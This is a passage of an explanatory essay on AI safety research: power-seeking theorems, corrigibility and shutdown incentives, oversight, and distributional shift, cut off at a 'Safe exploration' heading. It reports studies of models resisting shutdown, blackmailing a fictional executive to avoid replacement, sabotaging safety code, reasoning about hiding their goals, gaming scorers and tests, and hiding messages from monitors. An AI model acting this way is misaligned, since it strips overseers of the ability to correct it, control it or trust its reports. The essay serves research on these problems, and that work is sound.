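1. If a cheap lunch in the region fits with some best strategy, then at least one best strategy takes resources from that region.
2. If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every best strategy takes resources from that region.
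3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

In their "Bit Universe" example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently spoils the digit, or use one unit to flip a digit. In one case, the agent gets a point for each 1 in its own region, which starts as 0000, while the human region starts as 1111. Using only its own region, it can burn two 0s and flip the other two to 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four human digits, it can flip all its own 0s to 1s and score 4.

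Suppose the agent also values each 1 in the human region at 0.2 points. Leaving the region alone is worth 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 points, which is still less than 4, so the agent burns all four digits. It would spare them only if it valued each 1 at more than 0.5 points. Even then, it would be protecting only the 1s, so if people preferred a pattern with 0s in it, the agent would overwrite or burn nearly all the 0s.

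The model also addresses the objection that intelligent agents would trade with people instead of robbing them. Its agent trades only while trade yields more than taking resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't difficult, and that people who already found Omohundro's argument obvious will find them trivial, but they add a clear list of assumptions. The agent is a maximizer that knows more or less everything, so the model can't show when a limited system would start behaving like this. The model also treats the agent as separate from the universe, so it can represent the agent's own destruction only crudely. It therefore supports the claim about resources better than the claim about shutdown.

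### Counting the goals that favour power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues addressed shutdown more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten states get random rewards from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. So staying on is the best choice for nine out of ten reward functions, although none of them explicitly rewards survival.

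Their theorems are more general and give "almost any goal" a precise meaning. They cover every way of swapping a reward function's rewards among the possible outcomes. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where an agent can be shut down, most of the resulting functions make it best to keep more options open.

But engineers don't choose reward functions at random. If they successfully train a robot to value shutting down when asked, it doesn't matter that nine other outcomes exist. The 2021 theorems also describe optimal behaviour, while trained systems only approximate it and may generalize in unexpected ways. The theorems give a reason to expect a badly specified goal to favour staying on, but they don't show how often training produces such goals.

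Philosophers have also examined this step. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes it as the claim that many kinds of agents will find power useful for their goals and hence pursue it. The two halves of that claim need different evidence, since a system might not notice that power would be useful, or might have been trained not to pursue it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) analyzed the argument using abstract decision theory and concluded that it contains "at least an element of truth" but may have limited predictive value.

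### Attempts to remove the incentive

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the default incentives to resist. A simple test case is a system with a button that switches it from its normal goal to a shutdown goal. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements. The system should want to preserve the button and its effect, even if it can modify itself. It shouldn't try to stop anyone from pressing the button, or try to get someone to press it. MIRI's report adds that the system should have reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. Otherwise a designer could meet the other requirements by deceiving the system, and the safeguard would depend on the system not knowing the truth.

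Rewarding a system for shutting down when people want it to might remedy this, but it would also give the system an incentive to make people want to shut it down. Taylor and colleagues credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, is more optimistic about a related design in which shutdown is the system's final goal, because such a system would shut itself down instead of doing harm if it escaped human control. Goldstein acknowledges that it would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

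**Utility indifference** adjusts the rewards so that the system expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Let N be the score from normal work and S the score from shutting down. The system gets N if nobody presses the button, and S plus a compensation if someone does:

compensation = expected N − expected S

If N is 10 and S is 2, the compensation is 8, and the system expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. It has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button or to trick them into pressing it. It also has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire breaks and repairing it would lower the system's score by 0.01, the system expects 10 without the repair and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the wire broken. It would also accept a software update that deleted the button, or build a helper that ignored it. In effect, it plans as though nobody will ever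 press the button. After analysing several proposals, *Corrigibility* concluded that none had met all the requirements and that the problem was still "wide-open".

Safe interruptibility concerns what a system learns from being interrupted. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) summarizes Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on it. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through corridor A for 10 points or corridor B for 8, but operators stop it and send it back half the time when it uses A. The Sarsa algorithm updates its estimates using the action the robot actually takes next, including one an operator forces on it, so it would value A at about 5 and learn to use B, where nobody interrupts it. The Q-learning algorithm uses the best available next action, even if the robot doesn't take it, so it still values A at 10.

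Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense and that a modified Sarsa can be too. They proved a similar result for ideal agents in deterministic environments. However, an agent that learns as though interruptions won't happen has no more reason to maintain its off switch than an indifferent agent has. The guarantee covers operators who override the agent's choices. If they instead cut the power and this lowers the agent's score, Q-learning will take that into account like any other fact about the environment.

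**Uncertainty about the objective** gives a system a reason to accept correction if it believes its operators know the right objective. Suppose it has a plan that is worth either 10 or −10, and the operator can correctly tell which 95% of the time. If the system is 60% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the operator decide is worth 5.5, because the operator stops most bad plans. If the system is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.8 and letting the operator decide is worth only 9.4. The two options are equal at 95%, so the system should bypass the operator once it trusts its own judgement more than the operator's.

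That would be fine if the system's confidence were justified. Taylor and colleagues warn that if a value-learning system were ever confidently wrong, the usual incentives to deceive operators and resist shutdown would return immediately. Their example is a system that becomes convinced that people ultimately value only the internal sensation of pleasure, and gathers resources to put as many people as possible on opiates. They also suggest a system that "knows it is flawed" and wants to shut down when people try to shut it down. But a naive version would rely on a model of its possible flaws, and that model could itself be flawed.

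Each of these methods addresses only part of the problem. MIRI hoped to find a more general method that would remove all instrumental incentives, including unforeseen ones. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had less reason to pursue this because it sought problems that were ready for experiments. In 2016 researchers could prove theorems about shutdown or test interruptions in simple simulations, but they had no systems that understood their operators' plans.

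### Experiments with language models

By 2025 researchers had systems that resisted shutdown, at least in a limited sense. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they had finished. The models could interfere with the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

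Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that ambiguous instructions explained the result. The models had a task and an instruction that would prevent them from finishing it, and it was unclear which mattered more. When the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, no longer resisted. This is strong evidence against a fixed drive for self-preservation in those models, but weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, in which the robot also resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish.

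Palisade then tested more models with varied instructions, and reported in a September 2025 paper that some still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, in some cases up to 97% of the time. How often they did so depended on the wording. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules. Ambiguity therefore probably explains much of the behaviour but not all. The tasks were simple maths problems, so a model had little to lose by stopping, and a habit of finishing tasks seems a likelier cause than reasoning about future consequences.

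Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The model would almost certainly be replaced if it did nothing, so by the same reasoning as in the sandwich robot example, even a risky attempt at blackmail could be worthwhile.

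The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other options, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have noticed that the situation was artificial. In a version where Claude Opus 4 had to say whether it thought the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. This could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make tests less reassuring. The 96% figure measures what a model can do in one carefully chosen situation, and can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen elsewhere.

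In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that connects reward hacking to MIRI's worry about concealment. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks where they knew cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training hadn't rewarded. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of runs, and in about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-like conversations but not in some more autonomous tasks.

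The researchers found that when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the model had generalized from what cheating implied about its character, rather than reasoning that concealment would protect its objective. Concealment can therefore arise without the goal-directed reasoning in MIRI's argument. The study's main limitation is that the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also disguised their cheating, but they hid it from an automatic scorer, not from programmers who might have changed their objective.

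In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%. An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive operators or avoid shutdown, so the figure is weak evidence about motives. Such counts also omit any actions a system manages to hide.

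## Human oversight: costly feedback or actions that are hard to judge

Programmers can repair a flawed objective only if someone notices that the system is behaving badly. Both agendas include a problem about the person overseeing the system. Scalable oversight, in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", concerns a person who could judge the system's work correctly, but for whom doing so often is too expensive. Informed oversight, on MIRI's list, concerns a person who may have plenty of time to give ratings but still gets them wrong, because the work is hard to judge or the system is misleading them. Taylor and colleagues describe the two problems as related but "slightly different". The remedies differ more, since scalable oversight requires methods that work with fewer judgements, while informed oversight requires ways to make the judgements more accurate.

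### Making a few good judgements go further

If a thorough inspection of the office takes three hours and the cleaning robot needs 1,000 practice runs, inspecting every run would take 3,000 hours. Inspecting a random 10% would take 300 hours, but a robot that learned only from those 100 runs would learn very slowly.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a setting called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its runs but researchers score it on all of them. If the agent sees its reward on 100 of 1,000 runs, for example, the challenge is to use the other 900 to learn almost as quickly as if it had seen the reward on every run. In one version the agent sees the reward on random runs, and in another it can ask for the reward on the runs where seeing it would be most useful.

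The agent therefore has to find proxies that predict the reward and learn when to trust them. The robot might notice that a thorough inspection usually agrees with the answer to "is the room clean?", and later that a quick check for visible dirt usually agrees with both. Amodei and colleagues thought this might encourage agents to be open with people. A robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a worse guide to the real reward, so it loses a source of feedback that is easy to get. But this works only if the thorough inspection is accurate, because if the inspectors never lift the rug, the robot learns that hiding messes earns reward.

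"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. Researchers would then move to Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen frames, such as those where an enemy ship blows up. If learning was efficient enough, people could eventually supply the rewards themselves, perhaps for a walking robot. Researchers could also test safety by letting an agent change the score on the screen without changing the real score.

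Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the amount of feedback people have to give. A top-level agent gives sub-agents a few broad tasks, such as "clean the kitchen", and they give smaller tasks to their own sub-agents. Each agent rewards the ones below it for completing their tasks. If the top-level agent assigns ten tasks a day and each takes 1,000 movements, a person has to give feedback on ten decisions instead of 10,000 movements.

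Amodei and colleagues mention in a footnote that a sub-agent may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the person's. Delegation saves the person's time, but the oversight problem recurs at every level.

### Imitating people and seeking their approval

MIRI's interest in oversight began with the difficulty of writing down human values. Taylor and colleagues considered giving a system the goal of doing what a trusted person would have done after some time to think. If the system pursued this goal correctly, the result should be no worse than if the trusted person had the system's abilities. The goal still needs a careful definition, because a system might try to operate on the person's brain to find out what they would have done.

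Engineers could train such a system with a generative adversarial network, in which an imitator answers questions and a distinguisher guesses whether each answer came from a person or from the imitator. The imitator learns to fool the distinguisher. If the distinguisher can detect errors in grammar but not in content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong. In the version of her talk that MIRI published, Taylor asked whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so by how much. She worried that a smarter imitator could do very inhuman things that were too subtle for the distinguisher to notice.

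If each answer is equally likely to come from the person or the imitator, the best possible distinguisher guesses correctly with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any kind of answer. If that distinguisher is right only 51% of the time, d is 0.02, so a harmful kind of answer that the person gives once in 1,000 times has at most a 2.1% chance of coming from the imitator. But a weak distinguisher could also be right 51% of the time when d is close to 1. The 2.1% limit therefore depends on the distinguisher being about as good as possible at spotting the differences that matter, and even a 2.1% chance is far too high if the answer would be catastrophic.

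Imitation might also be inefficient. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system may need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering.

Christiano's approval-directed agents avoid some of this difficulty. Such an agent takes actions that a person would approve of after time to consider them, rather than copying what a person does. Engineers could train one by having people rate its actions, as in TAMER, an existing framework where a learner seeks short-term human approval. This approach assumes that a smarter overseer with enough time can judge a simpler agent's work.

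### A novel, a cat picture and a report

MIRI's agenda uses a plagiarized novel as a counterexample to the assumption that a judge who is smarter than a system can evaluate its work, since such a judge may still miss the copying. With unlimited time, the judge could compare the novel with every other novel, so the example is hard to judge partly because checking it takes too long.

Taylor and colleagues give a cleaner example, which they admit is less plausible. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't sending messages to system C. The least significant digits of a picture's pixel values would normally be random, so A can hide a message there, encrypted with C's public key so that only C can read it. Without C's private key, B has no effective way to tell such a picture from one without a hidden message, even if B is more intelligent than A.

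But A could easily prove that it had cheated by revealing the message and the random numbers it used for the encryption, since B could then repeat the encryption and compare the results. In both examples, the system being judged has information that would make the judge's job easy.

Christiano therefore suggested training a system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate it. For the novel, the report could list the works that the story copies from or refers to. Taylor and colleagues want the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the action's score by revealing plagiarism. The difficulty is getting a system to write such a report. Suppose an overseer gives up to 10 points for a story and another 10 for a report that seems complete:

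| What the system does | Story | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own story and lists no sources | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Copies a better story and lists the source | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies a better story and lists no sources | 9 | 10 | 19 |

The last option wins because the overseer can't tell a truthful empty list from a false one. The notes to Taylor's talk include the obvious question of whether the same concerns apply to the report as to the story.

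Even with the right incentive, nobody knew what form the report should take. A list of books would help the overseer detect plagiarism but not hidden messages, for which the overseer would need the message and the random numbers. Taylor and colleagues also asked what would happen if the system could misbehave in a third way that nobody had considered. A fixed form would have no place to report it. Free text would, but it could also contain a persuasive defence of bad work, so the overseer would have to judge the report as well as the action. Taylor and colleagues thought making systems more transparent was a good first step, but existing work hadn't addressed systems that might manipulate their supervisors.

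*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* looks for a scoring rule that makes plagiarism a losing strategy on average. Its general version forbids any action that some explanation would reveal to be worse than it first appeared. This avoids listing offences in advance, but the overseer must be able to understand the explanation.

The two oversight problems are also connected in practice, because an overseer who knows enough to judge an advanced system will probably need a lot of resources. If judging an action takes ten times the resources of producing it, judging every action multiplies the total by eleven. Judging 10% of the actions only doubles the total, and judging 1% adds a tenth. So a solution to informed oversight might be practical only with the methods of scalable oversight.

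### Learning from comparisons in 2017

A year after the agendas appeared, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, carried out much of the experimental plan in "Concrete Problems". Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip closer to the desired behaviour. The agents learned from these choices and saw no reward from the environment.

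Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, trying to maximize the reward that a neural network predicted.
2. The system picked pairs of clips and sent them to a person. It preferred pairs on which several versions of the reward predictor disagreed.
3. The predictor learned from the person's choices.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). For totals of 2 and 1, this is 73%. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the probability to 71%.

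| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most, but failure on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated cheetah running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
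| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time |

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, well below the 10% in the original proposal. Each benchmark task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and each of the two new robot behaviours took less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for computing, so human feedback was no longer much more expensive than the rest of the training.

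The experiments also showed that a learned proxy can fail when researchers collect all the comparisons at the start. One agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. Collecting feedback throughout training worked much better.

This was strong evidence that a small amount of human feedback could teach a system tasks that people can judge by watching. It was much weaker evidence about informed oversight, because almost anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip. The task that came closest to being hard to judge was Qbert, where the researchers suspected that the short clips had confused people.

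### Weak judges and stronger systems

Researchers later began to use "scalable oversight" for MIRI's problem as well. Overman and Bayati credit the term to "Concrete Problems" but define it as reliably supervising systems that may be more capable than the evaluator. The problem in "Concrete Problems" didn't require the system to be more capable than the person.

Much of this newer work compares two ways of helping a judge. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were human, many of the errors occurred because they obscured the relevant evidence. This is a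 bad sign for reports that a system writes about its own work, although researchers had assigned the consultants their wrong answers.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap. One model solved a coding or logic problem and argued for its answer. In some runs, a critic that was free to agree or disagree also gave its view. A weaker model then judged the answer. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

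| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

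A simpler prompt halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked answers much less often once a critic was involved. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique was enough.

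Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a law. They also chose problems whose answers a program can check, and they don't know whether the result extends to work such as creative writing, as in MIRI's plagiarism example.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an alternative to debate in which models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. With the weakest judge, the method beat debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges it did slightly worse. These results come from one pair of models.

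Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An overseer with rating G beats a system with rating H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so an overseer rated 400 points lower in a game wins about 9% of the time. But skill at a particular game may rise faster or slower than general ability, so they fitted separate curves relating the two for overseers and opponents in four games.

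They then calculated the chance of success when the system was 400 points ahead in general ability. Overseers could work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The results were:

- 51.7% for debate
- 13.5% for Mafia, a game of finding a hidden traitor
- 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in code
- 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape

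Every stage has to succeed, so five stages that each have a 90% chance of success will all succeed only 59% of the time. All four figures fall further for stronger systems. Debate did best because greater general ability improved judges but hardly made debaters more persuasive. Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate to deceive the judge, but advanced systems might.

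Another approach trains a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and measures how much of its full ability the strong model reaches. A score of 0 means it does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. For Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters in the strong model and 0.5 billion in the teacher.

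Anthropic found that the Claude instances also exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. The improvement later vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A high average can also hide important errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong on the examples its weak teacher doesn't understand.

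Researchers in these studies could check the results against known answers or fixed rules, which would be impossible for a system whose work no available judge understood. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about alignment research, some of which is hard to supervise. Training systems directly on human feedback isn't enough for such work, because human approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

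### Approval without hindsight

A method from Google DeepMind takes up the idea of approval-directed agents and tries to limit what a system learns to do beyond its overseer's understanding. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize its present reward plus all its expected future rewards. Their agent maximizes only the reward for its current step. To keep it from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step looks for the future:

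reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must judge whether each step looks like a good idea before seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write test cases so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained with MONA on the same feedback got a lower measured score but wrote better programs. It gained nothing from writing test cases that made its next step easier.

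In a second test, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, while MONA did not. More generally, training a capable system against a monitor can teach it to hide unwanted behaviour instead of stopping it. The third test was a simple grid world, in which agents that planned further ahead learned to block a camera to collect extra reward, but a fully short-sighted agent did not.

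The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers based it on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy.

MONA comes closer to passing MIRI's test than blinding or trip wires do. It doesn't rely on the agent being unaware of a trick, because training gives the agent no reward for setting one up. However, the agent might have acquired other reasons to do so elsewhere, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. The agent could also plagiarize a novel in one step, so the overseer still needs something like MIRI's report.

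Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense in advance would probably have discouraged it. The researchers therefore don't recommend MONA for present systems, for which they suggest better monitoring first. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably.

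## Unfamiliar situations: distributional shift, ambiguity and safe exploration

However people oversee an AI system, it will meet situations that nobody prepared it for, and it needs to recognize them. "Concrete Problems" calls this problem robustness to distributional shift, and MIRI's report calls it inductive ambiguity identification. MIRI's report says the two framings differ only slightly and that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". But the papers set very different standards for a solution. "Concrete Problems" asks for systems that usually perform well and recognize when they don't, while MIRI's report asks for systems that make no significant mistakes after some period of learning.

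In a well-known parable that Taylor and colleagues use to explain the challenge, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well after seeing very little data. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. A more capable network wouldn't necessarily have done better, because sorting by brightness and sorting by tank type both fit the photographs perfectly. The army needed a network that would notice it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about one.

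The examples in "Concrete Problems" are about overconfidence. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence in its mistakes. A cleaning robot that has never seen an office pet may try to wash it with soap. A wrong medical diagnosis is more dangerous if the system reports it with such high confidence that nobody checks it.

### Reweighting the training data

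Amodei and colleagues call the distribution of cases in training p₀ and the distribution of cases in use p*. Designers usually have many labelled examples (cases with the correct answer attached) from p₀, and few or none from p*.

Suppose the cleaning robot learned what it may wash from 10,000 labelled objects, of which 1% were animals. It then works in an animal shelter, where 50% of the objects it encounters are animals. If it misclassifies 30% of animals and 1% of other objects, its error rate is 1.3% on the training mix and 15.5% in the shelter.

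Importance weighting lets the designers calculate the second figure without labels from the shelter. They count each training example p*(x)/p₀(x) times, where x is the input. An animal gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and anything else gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5. The weighted error rate is 15.5%. The designers can also retrain the robot with the same weights.

However, the estimate now depends mostly on 100 animals. One more mistake on an animal raises the estimated error rate by half a percentage point, about 100 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary object. By a standard rule of thumb, the 10,000 weighted examples give an estimate only about as precise as 400 examples from the shelter would. If animals had been one in 10,000 of the training objects, the weight would be 5,000, and there would be a 37% chance that the training set had no animals to reweight. The variance of the estimate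 is very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p* are close, so the method is least useful for the least familiar situations.

It also relies on the covariate shift assumption that the right answer for a given input is the same in training and in use. A harsh cleaning material may suit a factory floor but ruin an office floor, so if the robot's camera shows only the stain, the same input has a different right answer in each place. Designers can't test the assumption without labels from the new setting, and Amodei and colleagues consider this especially worrying for safety because the system could fail silently.

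### Performing reasonably

The goal in "Concrete Problems" is a system that "performs reasonably" on p*, meaning that it often performs well and can detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

The second part can be achievable when the first isn't. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes unsupervised risk estimation, which is estimating how often a system is wrong from unlabelled cases. Some versions assume that certain errors are independent. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%). An engineer who sees them agree on 82% of new cases can therefore infer a 10% error rate without knowing the answers, provided that the classifiers do better than chance. But two tank classifiers that had both learned to detect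 brightness would always agree, and the same calculation would give an error rate of zero.

A system that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to decide how to respond. Asking a person is the natural choice, but there may be no time, or it may be unclear what to ask. An agent could also fall back on a cautious policy or gather more information, for instance by moving closer to someone it can't hear. Amodei and colleagues thought reinforcement learning had made little use of this kind of information gathering.

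"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and testing whether its confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech. The transcriptions don't have to be good. A recognizer that got 60% of accented words right and reported 60% confidence in them would count as a success.

### Zero significant mistakes

That recognizer would not be good enough for Taylor and colleagues, who wanted guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They acknowledge that this may seem extreme by the usual standards of machine learning, but think it necessary where a small mistake can be catastrophic.

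MIRI's agenda rejects conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one about 95% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions, that allows about 500 errors. The guarantee is an average, so if 500 of the cases were unfamiliar, all the errors could fall on those. Even a 99.99% guarantee would allow about one error. Conformal prediction also assumes, roughly, that the order of the cases doesn't matter. That would be false if the Soviet army found out about a classifier built to detect its tanks and began disguising them.

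MIRI's preferred starting point was the "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) framework of Li, Littman and Walsh (2008). The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. In each round it receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen, and either answers or outputs "I don't know". One wrong answer fails the whole run. The learner can output "I don't know" only a limited number of times, and each time it then observes the right answer, possibly with noise.

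When the set of hypotheses is finite and the feedback has no errors, the learner can answer only if all the hypotheses that fit the evidence agree. Suppose an office has eight cupboards and the robot assumes that exactly one is dangerous to open, so it has eight hypotheses. At each cupboard, the hypothesis that this is the dangerous one disagrees with the others, so the robot asks a person. Every question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so after at most seven questions only one is left. The robot can then make 10,000 decisions about the cupboards without another question or a mistake. In general, a learner with n hypotheses needs at most n − 1 questions.

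This protects the robot only if the truth is in its set. The table shows what happens if it reaches the cupboards in order:

| Cupboard | If only 8 is dangerous | If 3 and 8 are both dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Asks, and learns they are safe | Asks, and learns they are safe |
| 3 | Asks, and learns it is safe | Asks, and learns it is dangerous |
| 4 to 7 | Asks, and learns they are safe | Opens them without asking |
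| 8 | Leaves it shut without asking | Opens it without asking |

In the second case the robot has only one hypothesis left after cupboard 3, so it has no conflicting predictions and stops asking questions. The limit on questions still holds, as Li and colleagues point out, but its answers may be wrong. Because the robot learns the right answers only by asking, it can't correct these mistakes.

In the version of her talk that MIRI published, Taylor says the true hypothesis realistically won't be in the set, because the universe is too large for a system to represent in full. Designers can enlarge the set, but the system may then have to ask more questions. If the robot allows for any combination of dangerous cupboards, it has 256 hypotheses and has to ask about every cupboard, because it can't infer anything about one from another. For a version of KWIK that tolerates some false assumptions,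 the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when all the hypotheses are linear.

Noise weakens the guarantee too. To learn the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, the formula Li and colleagues give allows 185 "I don't know" answers. Getting within 0.01 takes more than 18,000, still with a 5% chance of failure. No one knew how to do this for rich sets of hypotheses either. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* says it is hard to prove that KWIK works for anything more complex than a small finite set or a class of linear predictors. Taylor and colleagues wanted to extend it to neural networks.

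Taylor was also trying a Bayesian approach, in which the system's starting beliefs can be wrong but not completely wrong. Let f be a full pattern of right answers, P(f) the true probability of that pattern and Q(f) the probability that the system gives it. Her "grain of truth" assumption is that

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

So P(f) is never more than k times Q(f), and by the same argument as for quantilizers, the true expected harm of any policy is at most k times what the system's beliefs imply. If k is 1,000 and the expected harm under the system's beliefs is one in a billion, the true expected harm is at most one in a million. The assumption fails in the cupboard example because the robot gives the true pattern a probability of zero, so no k is large enough. Taylor reported initial results suggesting that, at least in some cases, a system could do well under this assumption while avoiding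 catastrophes.

### Safe exploration

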